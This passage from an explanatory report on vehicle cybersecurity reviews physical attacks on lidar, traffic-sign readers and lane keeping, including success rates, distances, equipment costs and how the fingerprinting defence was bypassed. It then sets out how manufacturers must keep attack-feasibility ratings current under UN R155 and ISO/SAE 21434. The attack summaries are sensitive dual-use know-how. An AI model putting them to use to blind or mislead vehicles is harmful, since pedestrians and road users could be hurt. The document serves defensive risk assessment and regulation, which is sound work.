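Until then, according to Sato and colleagues, no physical test had worked against a car driving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. The difficulty was aiming, because a one-degree error moves the beam about 1.7 metres off target at a distance of 100 metres. The researchers could not find the lidar with an ordinary camera even at 10 metres, so they used an infrared camera, which shows the lidar's beam as a bright spot. They also used a precise motor and two lasers with wider lenses.

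They set up this equipment beside a private test road, 10 metres from a pedestrian, and drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards it at up to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. Against a newer lidar without fingerprinting, the Livox Horizon, the high-frequency attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting the driver's or the computer's reaction time.

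The results for the fingerprinting AT128 are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h, the adapted attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The researchers attribute the drop to their receiver, which sometimes missed the lidar's beam. But the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that range even without an attack, so the test gives no clear evidence that the attack had any effect there. The Horizon result is much stronger because its detector found the pedestrian every time at the same range without an attack.

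In separate tests, a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, a popular open-source driving system, failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. It also stopped in front of a wall that existed only in its point cloud. These tests showed physical consequences that earlier studies had only simulated, but the vehicle drove at no more than 5 km/h in the crash test and 15 km/h in the wall test. It carried an older lidar, and its software detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a trained model. The researchers did not attack a production car, and they acknowledge that commercial operators may have their own protections.

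The table sets out the main lidar results. The last column is an inference from those results, not a score that the researchers assigned.

| Attack | Lidar | Test | Result | Effect on required effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake obstacle, 2019 | VLP-16 | Indoors, then recorded road data | About 75% success | Attack works, but needs the model |
| Fake car, 2020 | VLP-16 | Recorded road data | About 80% success | Less knowledge |
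| Fake car, 2023 | Newer, random timing | Simulation from measurements | 16–34% average success on one training set | More time and expertise |
| Object removal, 2023 | XT32, fingerprinting | Stationary | 2.1% of points removed | More time and expertise |
| Adapted removal, 2025 | XT32, fingerprinting | Stationary | 96% of points removed | Less time and expertise |
| Object removal, 2025 | Livox Horizon | 60 km/h, from 110 metres | At least 96% success up to 20 metres | Easier window of opportunity |

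The attack-potential method does not include success rate among its five factors, so an engineer has to translate success rates into effort. The removal attack on a fingerprinting lidar is an example. Before anyone could bypass the fingerprint, an engineer might have assumed up to six months of work (17 points), an expert (6), restricted knowledge of the sensor (3), an easy window of opportunity (1) and bespoke equipment (7). The total of 34 makes feasibility very low. With a published method, the time might fall to a month (4) and the knowledge to public (0), which gives 18 points, or medium feasibility.

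The equipment score in this example is open to dispute. The road-test system cost about $2,300 in parts, and the signal generator, power supplies and laptop used with it cost another $11,400. The generator accounted for $6,700 of that, but the researchers say a device costing a few hundred dollars could replace it. Anyone can buy the components, which suggests specialised equipment (4), but somebody has to build the system, which suggests bespoke (7). If the equipment counts as specialised and a proficient person can follow the published method, the total drops to 12 and feasibility becomes high.

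### Lidar work in 2026

Attackers can also target how a vehicle estimates its own position. Many systems match each new lidar scan with earlier ones, and false points can make the estimated position drift. Earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many real features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack considerably more successful in such places by changing the false points over time. They also describe a defence that checks the lidar's position estimate against motion sensors that autonomous vehicles commonly carry. A manufacturer could therefore have reason to raise the rating for a vehicle that lacks this check but not for one that already has it.

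*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the removal attack as one of the most effective lidar attacks and reports that existing countermeasures don't reliably prevent a car from missing pedestrians. Once the attack has turned the point cloud into noise, too little information remains in it to recover the scene. The paper therefore proposes rebuilding the scene from the full light signal that reaches the sensor, before the lidar reduces that signal to points. Even if this works well, it can help a vehicle already on the road only if the vehicle's lidar makes the full signal available.

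Detecting the attack is easier than undoing it. Sato and colleagues point out that this kind of random noise is distinctive and that a car could respond by slowing down. They also expect cameras and radar to help, although they consider current methods of combining sensors far from sufficient. Slowing down would mainly reduce the harm, which belongs in the impact rating, and would not change how hard the attack is to carry out.

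### Altered signs proved harder to reproduce

Physical attacks on traffic signs go back to 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues designed patterns that change a model's output under varied physical conditions and look enough like graffiti for passers-by to ignore. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's research centre examined how much work such an attack would take in practice. They chose a later attack called GRAPHITE because it was advanced and came with code and documentation.

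Feasibility can be split into two parts. Reproducibility is whether someone can get a published attack to work from its paper and code. Applicability is whether the attack still works outside the conditions its developers chose. GRAPHITE uses white-box access to the model to calculate a sticker, then tests the sticker on many copies of a picture, altered to imitate changes in viewpoint and light. It measures success as the share of those copies that the model still misreads. The ten signs in the test included speed limits of 30 and 80.

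The researchers needed considerable effort to get the attack running because the paper omitted some settings and the published code had faults. Their version then reached 75.37%, close to the published 77.53%. But when they computed the stickers with a different set of image transformations, the average fell to 54.97%. The attack seemed to depend partly on the transformations its developers had used.

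They next simulated mistakes in printing and placing the sticker, and changes in the camera's view. With only slight blur and noise, the stickers worked on 70% of the pictures. A strong change of perspective reduced this to 23%, and the worst combination, a rotated and discoloured sticker in a brighter picture, reduced it to 7%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between signs, so an attacker who can choose which sign to alter may do better. The researchers also printed stickers on ordinary paper and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made little difference, but a small change in the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail.

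Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that these difficulties would "realistically lower any threat assessment" for sign attacks, because an attacker who has the published code still has work to do. If repairing the code and making a reliable sticker takes more than a month, the score for elapsed time is 17. An engineer who assumed the attacker needed only a week would score it 1. That difference alone could move an attack path from high feasibility to low or very low.

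Their study doesn't justify a low feasibility rating for every sign reader, though. They tested one attack on a simple research model that classifies pictures of signs. A production system also has to find the sign in a street scene, and it can compare many images as the car approaches. Changes in angle and distance may defeat a sticker, but a system that reacts to a few wrong readings might still be vulnerable. Only a test on the actual system can show which effect matters more.

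The difficulty may also be temporary. The two researchers published their own working code, so a later attacker can start from it. AI agents have also begun to take over the work of repairing other people's research code. An analyst who bases a rating on the poor quality of published code should therefore record that reason, because a better version can appear at any time.

Hamon and Junklewitz also suggest that an attacker might cause a similar misreading by altering a sign at random. If that works on a particular car, this crude method determines the threat's overall rating, because the standard's example rule uses the easiest attack path. As long as an easier path remains, a failed attempt to reproduce a sophisticated sticker can lower only the rating of that path, not of the threat.

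### When an attacker learns from recorded traffic

The clearest published example of a changed feasibility rating is ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping comparison, which concerns vehicle control and involves no camera model or lidar detector.

The false lane positions have to resemble normal driving to escape detection. The model-based attacker calculates them from confidential design data. The other attacker fits a standard statistical model to recorded network traffic, which predicts the next position from the previous 40 readings, the steering commands and the car's rate of turn. The attacker then adds a small, slowly growing error to each prediction. The control software treats the error as real movement and steers to correct it.

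The scores show where the effort disappeared:

| Factor | Model-based attack | Attack from recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 (up to 1 month) | 1 (up to 1 week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 (confidential) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 21, low feasibility | 8, high feasibility |

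The recorded-traffic attack needs less time because fitting the statistical model is a routine calculation and the attacker doesn't have to find a flaw first. It needs less skill because the method is common outside the car industry. Working without the design data barely reduced the attack's effect, since both versions kept the car outside its lane for about 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack.

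This result resembles the step from 2019 to 2020 in lidar spoofing, when an attack stopped depending on access to the model. The evidence for lane keeping is narrower, however. It comes from ud din and Ahmed's simulation of a 380-kilogram electric vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, averaged over three runs. They assumed that the network does not check who sent a message and that the attacker can record and change traffic. On a car that authenticates its messages, an attacker would first have to defeat that protection, so the total of 8 points would no longer apply.

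## What must a manufacturer do after the vehicle is on the road?

A manufacturer must keep the risk assessment for a vehicle type current until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. This duty comes from UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or UN R155, which the European Union and many countries outside it apply to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles. The regulation doesn't mention attack feasibility ratings, but engineers use them to calculate risk, so an assessment based on what attackers could do five years ago is hardly current.

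Before it can sell a new vehicle type, a manufacturer needs approval for that type and a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS), the processes it uses to handle cyber risk. Most of the duties after sale fall under the CSMS, so approval authorities mainly check whether the company has working processes, not whether a particular component is rated correctly.

### The duties in UN R155

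The CSMS must cover development, production and post-production. Under paragraph 2.7, the post-production phase begins when the company stops making a vehicle type and ends when no vehicle of that type is still in operation. If production stops in 2034 and the last car stays in use until 2055, the phase lasts 21 years.

Paragraph 7.2.2.2 lists the processes the manufacturer must have. Item (f) requires processes "ensuring that the risk assessment is kept current", without defining "current". Item (g) covers processes to monitor for, detect and respond to cyberattacks, threats and vulnerabilities. It also requires the manufacturer to assess whether its security measures still work against newly identified threats. This requirement matters most for machine learning components, because it applies even if nobody has attacked a car. If the sign reader's rating relies on adversarial training and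 researchers publish a sticker that fools models trained this way, the manufacturer needs a process to check whether its own model still resists.

When a threat or vulnerability requires a response, paragraph 7.2.2.3 gives the manufacturer "a reasonable timeframe" to mitigate it, but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days.

Under paragraph 7.2.2.4, monitoring must be continual and include vehicles after their first registration. The manufacturer must be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. Logs are less useful for perception attacks than for attacks on a car's network. If a sticker causes the sign reader to misread a speed limit, the log may show only an ordinary reading of 80. The manufacturer could notice the error only if the car had stored something to compare it with, such as the speed limit on the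 map. Logs also can't reveal an attack that nobody has tried yet, so the manufacturer has to follow published research.

Paragraph 7.2.2.5 extends these duties to dependencies on suppliers. A camera supplier may have trained the sign-reading model and be the only company able to test it properly. In that case, the manufacturer needs a contract that requires the supplier to report new attacks and help with new tests for many years.

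At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the authority and confirm that its mitigations are still effective (paragraph 7.4.1). This is the closest UN R155 comes to a schedule for reviewing ratings, since a manufacturer can hardly confirm that a model still resists attack without checking what attackers have learned. But a year can be too long. Researchers presented their first method of bypassing lidar pulse fingerprinting in February 2024. If a manufacturer had relied on fingerprinting in a report that January, its next scheduled report would not have been due until January 2025. The regulation requires more frequent reports "if relevant", but the manufacturer has to recognise that a new attack is relevant.

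The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to fix measures that no longer work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate. The certificate is valid for at most three years (paragraph 6.7), and the authority renews it only after another positive assessment. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, the manufacturer can lose its approval for the vehicle types that depend on it.

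### How Italy audits these duties

The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) contains the criteria that Italy's auditors use. It draws on an official interpretation document for the regulation. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted that version in June 2022, according to *UN R155* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Authorities in other countries can use the same interpretation, although they may score companies differently.

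Italian auditors give each of 14 CSMS requirements a score of 2, 1 or 0. A company passes with an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros. An average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrective action and another audit. A company fails if its average is below 1.4 or if it gets a zero on any requirement.

A manufacturer fails the requirement to keep its risk assessment current if none of its processes requires an update. To meet the requirement, it must assess risks when significant events, such as a change in the cyber threat, may affect its vehicles, and update its assessments after relevant changes, which may include new threat information. Under the criteria for identifying and assessing risks, a "one-off" exercise is also a failure. A manufacturer that rated its sign reader before approval and had no plan to review the rating would therefore fail the audit, however careful the first rating was.

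The criteria list conferences as a possible source of information about risks, along with platforms where companies share threats and lessons from earlier vulnerabilities. Conferences are particularly important for machine learning components because researchers often present new attacks there long before anyone uses them on a road. A company that followed only reports of real incidents would have missed nearly all the lidar and sticker attacks described above.

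Auditors should consider the testing requirement unfulfilled if a company accepts vendors' claims without checking them or assumes that a system is secure because no one has found problems. Many image models whose defenses later failed had been considered secure on the same grounds. The company should also validate that its security measures remain effective until every vehicle that needs them reaches the end of its life.

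The company decides what response deadlines count as a "reasonable timeframe", according to how serious each risk is. It must be able to justify these deadlines and show that it monitors whether it meets them. The deadlines should cover both deciding on a response and carrying it out.

However, a company can pass the audit with a weak process for keeping its risk assessment current, as long as it has one. If it scores 1 on that requirement and 2 on the other 13, its average is 1.93, well above the pass mark. It could score 1 on four of the 14 requirements and still pass.

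The audit team spends at most six days on documents and five days on site. Its cybersecurity expert needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years of relevant work and a 40-hour course on UN R155 and ISO/SAE 21434, but doesn't need training in machine learning. Such a team can establish that a company reads research papers and records its decisions, but it is less likely to notice that engineers have misjudged what a new attack means for their model. Italy repeats its checks through surveillance audits at least every twelve months, so a company must regularly show that it follows its process in practice.

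### The four continual activities in ISO/SAE 21434

Manufacturers can use their work under ISO/SAE 21434 as evidence in these audits, especially their work under clause 8, which covers continual cybersecurity activities. ISO/SAE say these provide "information for ongoing risk assessments". The clause has four stages, and the output of each feeds the next.

| Activity | Input | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
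| Cybersecurity monitoring | Information from sources that the company has chosen | Sort the information using triggers, which are criteria defined in advance | Cybersecurity events, meaning information that needs a closer look |
| Event evaluation | Cybersecurity events and a description of the component | Check whether the event reveals a weakness in the component | Weaknesses |
| Vulnerability analysis | Weaknesses and design information | Check whether an attack path can exploit each weakness | Vulnerabilities, with reasons for ruling out the other weaknesses |
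| Vulnerability management | Vulnerabilities | Assess and treat the risk, or apply an available fix | Evidence that the company has dealt with each vulnerability |

Suppose researchers publish a paper and release a program that designs stickers to make models misread traffic signs. An engineer at the manufacturer sees the paper during monitoring. It matches a trigger because it concerns the same type of model as the company's sign reader, so it becomes a cybersecurity event. To evaluate the event, the engineer runs the program against the company's model. The model misreads many of the altered pictures, which is a weakness.

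In vulnerability analysis, the team then has to establish whether somebody could exploit the weakness on a road. It prints stickers, puts them on real signs and drives past with a test car. If the system misreads the signs, the team has found a vulnerability. It then rates the feasibility of the attack, taking the new program into account, uses that rating to assess the risk, and decides what to do.

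If the stickers fail in the road test, the team can rule out a vulnerability but has to record why. A reason such as "the sticker works only from directly in front" may no longer hold if somebody designs a better sticker, so the company needs to be able to find the decision again.

The sequence works best for newly discovered flaws, such as a programming error in a navigation unit. It fits machine learning less well, because engineers know at the design stage that adversarial examples can fool image models. A new paper may show only that an attacker can exploit this known weakness in a week instead of six months. An engineer who asks only whether the event reveals a new weakness might close the case at the second stage and leave the rating unchanged. To avoid this, the company can reopen the analysis when the effort needed for a known attack drops sharply, which would also fit the Italian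 criterion on new threat information.

Vulnerability management has a similar gap. The manufacturer may apply an available fix without a new TARA, which makes sense when delay would be dangerous. But if the supplier sends a retrained model and the manufacturer installs it without reviewing the file, the old rating will describe a model that is no longer in the car.

### When support ends before the vehicles do

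Clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 applies until cybersecurity support ends, which can be long before the last car is off the road. The post-production phase in UN R155 has no such cut-off. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard and stop monitoring when support ends, even though UN R155 would still require its cybersecurity management system to cover the remaining vehicles.

Under the interpretation that Italy uses, a CSMS may include processes for ending support for a vehicle type, possibly by disconnecting functions that the law doesn't require. For example, a manufacturer that can no longer defend its sign reader might stop the speed control from acting on the model's output. The driver would lose a feature, but the sticker could no longer make the car speed up. The manufacturer doesn't have this option if the law requires the function.

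In May 2026 Germany asked for guidance on the legal basis for rules that continue after production ends, and on which authority those rules address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*. It also asked what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer shuts down. UN R155 relies on the manufacturer to monitor, report and repair. Its main sanction, the loss of approvals, has little force against a company that no longer exists and reduced force against one that has stopped selling the vehicle.

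A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2602090015*, argues that UN R155 should contain a clearly time-limited support phase, partly because it may no longer be possible to extend older systems. This is a difficulty for perception models because an old control unit may be too slow to run a more robust model. A time limit would make a manufacturer's costs more predictable, but it would not make old cars harder to attack. The risk would pass to owners and other road users unless the owners scrapped their cars or lost the affected functions.

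UNECE requires manufacturers and authorities to keep approval documents for at least ten years after production ends. For the example car, last built in 2034, a company could discard the records behind its original ratings in 2044, eleven years before the last car stops running. Anyone who then had to revise a rating might not know why engineers had scored expertise or elapsed time as they did.

### What Annex 5 covers

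Annex 5 of UN R155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with mitigations for them. It does not mention machine learning, adversarial examples or altered road signs. Three of its entries come close:

| Entry | Example in the annex | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, spoofing of messages | False messages from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
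| 16.3, interference with sensors | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| 32.1, physical manipulation | A magnet that falsifies the reading of a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The spoofing entry is the weakest match because it belongs to a group of threats to communication channels, where a receiver can check a digital signature. Road signs and the light that returns to a lidar carry no signature. Pulse fingerprinting comes closest to such a check, but researchers have bypassed it.

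Entry 16.3 clearly covers someone firing a laser at a lidar, since that interferes with a sensor. But the listed mitigation does not help, because the attacker never logs in to anything. It is less clear whether the entry covers a sticker on a road sign, because the camera works normally and records what is there.

The gearbox example in entry 32.1 resembles the sticker more closely, because in both cases the attacker leaves the electronics alone and falsifies what the sensor measures. But the entry comes under the physical manipulation of systems, and a person who alters a sign may never touch the car, so measures against unauthorised access to the vehicle would not stop them.

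The most useful mitigation is in another part of the annex, next to entries on falsified driving data such as mileage and speed. The annex suggests only that manufacturers "could" counter the manipulation of sensor data by comparing information from different sources. For the sign reader, this could mean checking each speed limit against a map, and for a lidar, checking its detections against camera and radar.

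The missing entry does not exempt manufacturers from considering adversarial examples, because paragraphs 7.2.2.2(b) and 7.3.3 require them to consider relevant threats and risks beyond those in the annex. Government experts at a 2022 workshop concluded that Annex 5 should not become a checklist, because this could make the regulation less effective (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2022). Still, authorities must refuse approval if a manufacturer has ignored a threat in the annex. An explicit entry on attacks against perception models would therefore make them harder to overlook and give auditors a firm reason to ask about them.

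Such an entry may be added. In September 2026 the UN working group on vehicle cybersecurity invited its members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), but the group has not agreed on any new text.

### Rules for automated driving and AI

Newer rules either require monitoring of vehicles on the road or mention adversarial attacks, but as of December 2026 none clearly requires manufacturers to re-rate the feasibility of such attacks.

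On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

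The regulation relies more on a company's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will have to continuously monitor and report on their vehicles' performance (UN News, 2026). This monitoring might show that cars keep failing to detect pedestrians in one place, which could point to an attack, but it would not show that a laser system had become cheaper or that someone had published better attack code.

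GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal for guidance on the regulation that would come closer to covering such changes. The draft guidance listed a compromised safety-relevant control unit as a cybersecurity incident that manufacturers must report. The proposal would replace this with any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. A convincing laboratory attack on a perception unit could then be reportable before anyone had used it on a road.

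UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and requires the manufacturer to monitor them. Its most serious category of event is a collision that happens with the system switched on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off a protective device such as an airbag. Reports of these collisions provide evidence about harm but contain little information about the effort an attacker needed. The annual reports also stop when production does, whereas those under UN R155 cover the whole life of the vehicles.

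Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples. But Article 2(2) exempts type-approved vehicles from most of the Act, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components.

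Those requirements include regularly reviewing the risks throughout a system's life. If the Commission carried them over in full, manufacturers would have to protect their models against adversarial examples and keep reviewing that protection. Until then, manufacturers can use Article 15 as a guide to good practice, but it does not require them to re-rate a sign reader.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation. It mainly covers unsafe behaviour caused by a model's own errors and limitations. The document is a publicly available specification, not a full standard, and compliance is voluntary. A safety team that follows it may well find that the sign reader fails on damaged or dirty signs. This finding would also help the security team, because a model that misreads signs with accidental marks may be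 easy to fool deliberately.

### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

UN R155, clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 and Article 15 of the AI Act set no interval for re-rating an attack. A manufacturer must report to the authority every year and renew its certificate every three years, but it can do both without changing any rating. The three texts also don't specify how much easier an attack must become before the manufacturer acts, how to revise the rating, or which attacks to use when retesting a model.

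A fixed interval of two years would have been far too long for the lidar fingerprint, but reviews every two years could waste effort on a model that outsiders have attacked for years with little success. The regulation also covers everything from door locks to braking systems, and no single interval would suit them all.

The drawback is that two manufacturers could buy the same camera with the same machine learning model, read the same paper and reach different conclusions. One might raise the feasibility rating to high within a month, while the other might keep it at low on the grounds that the attack did not work in its own test. Both could pass an audit if their processes were in order.

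UN R155 is unlikely to set a re-rating interval soon. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the amendments under discussion in autumn 2026 mainly concern converted vehicles, the approval of separate components, and whether the same authority must issue both the CSMS certificate and the vehicle approval. None would set such an interval. Under its draft terms of reference, the working group will continue until November 2029, and cars that go on sale before then may stay in use into the 2040s.

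## What should trigger a new assessment?

A manufacturer should reassess an attack when new evidence contradicts an assumption behind one of its effort scores, even if nobody has found a new flaw in the vehicle. This matters especially for image models, because much new research only makes a known kind of attack easier.

### A known weakness that becomes easier to exploit

The usual monitoring process works well for software flaws. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two cars with different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the gateway that connects their internal networks. One car had version 1.1.0a, which contains a published memory error, and the other had a newer version without it. When such an error is published, the manufacturer learns of a problem it has to fix, and an engineer can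 find the affected car by comparing version numbers.

A paper on adversarial stickers seldom makes such a clear difference. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behavior" (quoted in Grimm, 2026, *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*). Susceptibility to adversarial examples is such a characteristic, and the sign reader had it from the start. It is also a vulnerability, because the engineers who rated the sticker attack before release had already described an attack path that exploits it. Neither label changes when the attack gets easier, because the definitions depend on whether an attacker can exploit the weakness, not on how much work that takes.

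The paper still counts as a cybersecurity event under the standard, but an engineer who looks only for a new weakness will find none. Grimm identifies a related gap. The standard mentions that evaluating an event can lead to updated threat scenarios, but it doesn't specify when a company should update the rest of its TARA, including the attack paths and their ratings.

Grimm proposes a separate process for managing TARAs that would help here. When a weakness comes to light, the team checks whether it already knows an attack path that exploits it. If so, the team updates the feasibility rating and the risk value where necessary. If not, the original analysis overlooked a threat. An easier version of a known sticker attack falls under the first case, but it might not reach this check. Grimm's process first sorts incoming information into weaknesses, events or both, and redefines an event as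 something that happens in a vehicle system. A paper that makes a known attack easier is neither a new weakness nor an event in this sense, so a manufacturer that adopts the process would need to add a category for changes in the effort an attack takes.

The standard already offers two ways around the problem. First, a newly discovered weakness is only an optional input to vulnerability analysis, so a team can re-rate feasibility directly from a paper. Second, a manufacturer that accepts a risk based on assumptions records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor, as Breier and Hou explain. For the sign reader, the claim might be that an expert needs more than a month to make a sticker that works on this model. A new paper can contradict that claim without revealing a new weakness.

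### Where the evidence appears

Vehicle companies rely heavily on sources that mainly cover software flaws. In industry surveys that Grimm reports, companies' own development documents were the most common source worldwide in 2023, but vulnerability databases and suppliers had overtaken them by 2024. Companies that considered themselves very mature were unusually likely to follow researchers and hacker forums. They also used vehicle data twice as often as other companies and programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws three times as often.

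In *Elevating TARA*, Vielberth, Raab and colleagues (2024) compiled a standard pool of 17 outside sources for vehicle risk assessments. It includes CVE, the public register of software flaws, and a matrix of attack methods from Auto-ISAC, a group where vehicle companies share threat information. It doesn't include preprint servers, academic conferences or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They intended the pool as a starting point for companies to extend. A company that used it unchanged would probably have learned of the sticker and lidar attacks late.

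For perception models, preprints usually give the earliest warning, but other researchers may not have checked the results. Security conferences and their workshops are more selective, and workshops can be early too. The first method of bypassing lidar fingerprinting appeared at a workshop a year before the full paper. Code repositories show when other people can use an attack, which may be long after the paper comes out. A team should keep watching a relevant paper's repository, because somebody may repair code that didn't work at first.

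ATLAS and the Auto-ISAC matrix help a team organise what it finds, but their entries usually appear after the research. Incident databases record past attacks and failures, so they give little warning of an attack that has only worked in a laboratory. Field data includes repair records, customer complaints and vehicle logs. A single misread sign proves little, but if several cars misread the same sign within a few days, somebody should inspect the sign.

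There is a lot of material even for ordinary software. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assembled 12,786 CVE entries and 140 reports of vehicle security events, using a public collection as it stood in December 2025. It selected the CVE entries by searching for software names and versions listed in the open-source licence notices of Hyundai Mobis, Volkswagen and Kia. This kind of filter doesn't work for attack papers, because researchers usually test public models rather than the one in the manufacturer's car.

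Attack papers have no central register like CVE, so they are harder to count. For *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) collected papers published since 2010 in leading conferences and journals. Computer vision, the field that includes sign reading, accounted for 56% of them. Attack research in this field rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. During those years, computer vision had three times as many attack papers as cybersecurity and ten times as many as language processing.

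With this much to read, a team has to decide what to examine first and what to discard. Grimm points out that "triage" in ISO/SAE 21434 covers only filtering, whereas in IT security it also means putting the most serious cases first. Grimm also recommends keeping information that seems irrelevant. An attack that fails on the sign reader this year may work once someone improves it, and the earlier test result will then save time.

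### Triggers tied to the five scores

A good trigger describes the evidence that would contradict a particular score. If engineers gave expertise 6 points because an attacker has to tune the attack by hand, the trigger should be the release of a program that needs no tuning. A keyword such as "traffic sign" is a simpler trigger, but it would match far too many papers and miss a new attack on image models in general.

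The table lists candidate triggers. Those marked "inference" are proposals that follow from the experiments on image models and lidar, not requirements of a standard.

| Trigger | Scores it can change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack on the same sensor or model family | Elapsed time and expertise; window of opportunity if it works from further away | Breier and Hou for hardware; inference for perception |
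| Adversarial examples made on a public model fool the component | Knowledge of the item, elapsed time | Inference |
| Somebody releases or repairs working attack code | Elapsed time, expertise, equipment | Inference |
| Attack equipment becomes cheaper or available ready-made | Equipment | Inference |
| Researchers break a defence on which the rating relies | Elapsed time, expertise | Inference |
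| An incident occurs in the field | Any of the five, depending on the attacker's method | Grimm |
| The car receives a new model, sensor or other update | Any of the five, in either direction | Grimm |

A match should lead to an examination rather than an automatic change in the rating. "The same model family", for example, is only a rough guide, because the success of the lidar attacks also depended heavily on each detector's training data. The manufacturer therefore has to try the attack on its own trained model before it can say how much easier the attack has become.

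A broken defence can trigger a new assessment only if engineers recorded that the rating relied on it. If the file contains only a total of 27 points, nobody will connect it with a paper that defeats a particular form of adversarial training. The team should also record whether the rating assumes that the model's parameters are secret, so that a leak prompts a new assessment.

Updates need attention because the same attack route can be harder in one car than in another. Yang and colleagues examined the door controllers in two cars. In both, the attack passed from the entertainment unit through the gateway to the controller. Its feasibility was medium in one car and high in the other, where the gateway had an exposed debugging port. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to keep configuration information until cybersecurity support ends. For a perception component, that information should identify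 the exact trained model in each car, since two versions with the same name may react differently to the same sticker.

### How close a score is to the next band

A team that receives several matches in a week can start with the attack paths closest to a higher feasibility rating. For example, a path that scores 20 has to lose only one point to move from low to medium feasibility, while a path that scores 24 has to lose five.

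But scores fall in steps, and some steps are much larger than others. When the time needed drops from the "up to 6 months" level to "up to 1 month", the score falls by 13 points. The largest single step is 6 points for window of opportunity, 4 for knowledge, 4 for equipment and 3 for expertise. The raw distance can therefore be misleading, as two hypothetical paths show:

| Factor | Path A | Path B |
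|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 3 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 31, very low feasibility | 25, very low feasibility |

The team should compare each path's distance from the next band with the largest drop in points that new evidence could plausibly cause. Path B is one point from the next band, but no single step can take it further than low feasibility. Path A is seven points away, but a published method that cuts the work to a month would bring it down to 18, which is medium. If the impact is severe, path A's risk value would rise from 2 to 4, and path B's would rise only to 3. A path that gets 17 points from elapsed time therefore deserves special attention even if its total is high.

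An attack path whose feasibility rises from low to medium may also now need penetration testing, in which specialists try to carry out the attack. Yang and colleagues treated every path with at least medium feasibility as a candidate for such testing and described this as industry practice.

Other facts can change the order. Under the standard's example rule, making one attack path easier won't raise a threat's overall rating if another path already has high feasibility. Grimm suggests also considering the possible impact, the number of affected vehicles, and whether the information is public. An attack that only a supplier's test team knows about is less urgent than one with code on the internet, although it may not stay secret.

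Whether a faster attack changes the feasibility rating depends on the rating method. Grimm describes HEAVENS 2.0, a vehicle risk model that rates expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3, where higher numbers mean an easier attack. It divides their sum by 12, and a result of at least 0.8 means high feasibility. The model doesn't consider elapsed time, so a paper that cuts an expert's work from six months to a week would leave the rating unchanged unless it also reduced the skill, knowledge, access or equipment needed. A manufacturer that uses this model needs to track elapsed time separately.

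### Event triggers, calendar reviews and repeated tests

The manufacturer can reassess when a trigger occurs, review its ratings on fixed dates, or regularly test the component against new attacks. Each method misses something that another would catch.

| Method | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Event triggers | Unpublished attacks, papers the team overlooks, and small changes that add up | Continuous reading and sorting, plus work on each match |
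| Calendar reviews | New attacks until the next date | Predictable effort, partly wasted if little has changed |
| Repeated tests with new attacks | Attacks the testers can't reproduce, and changes in secrecy or equipment prices | Skilled testers, access to the model, old control units and sometimes road tests |

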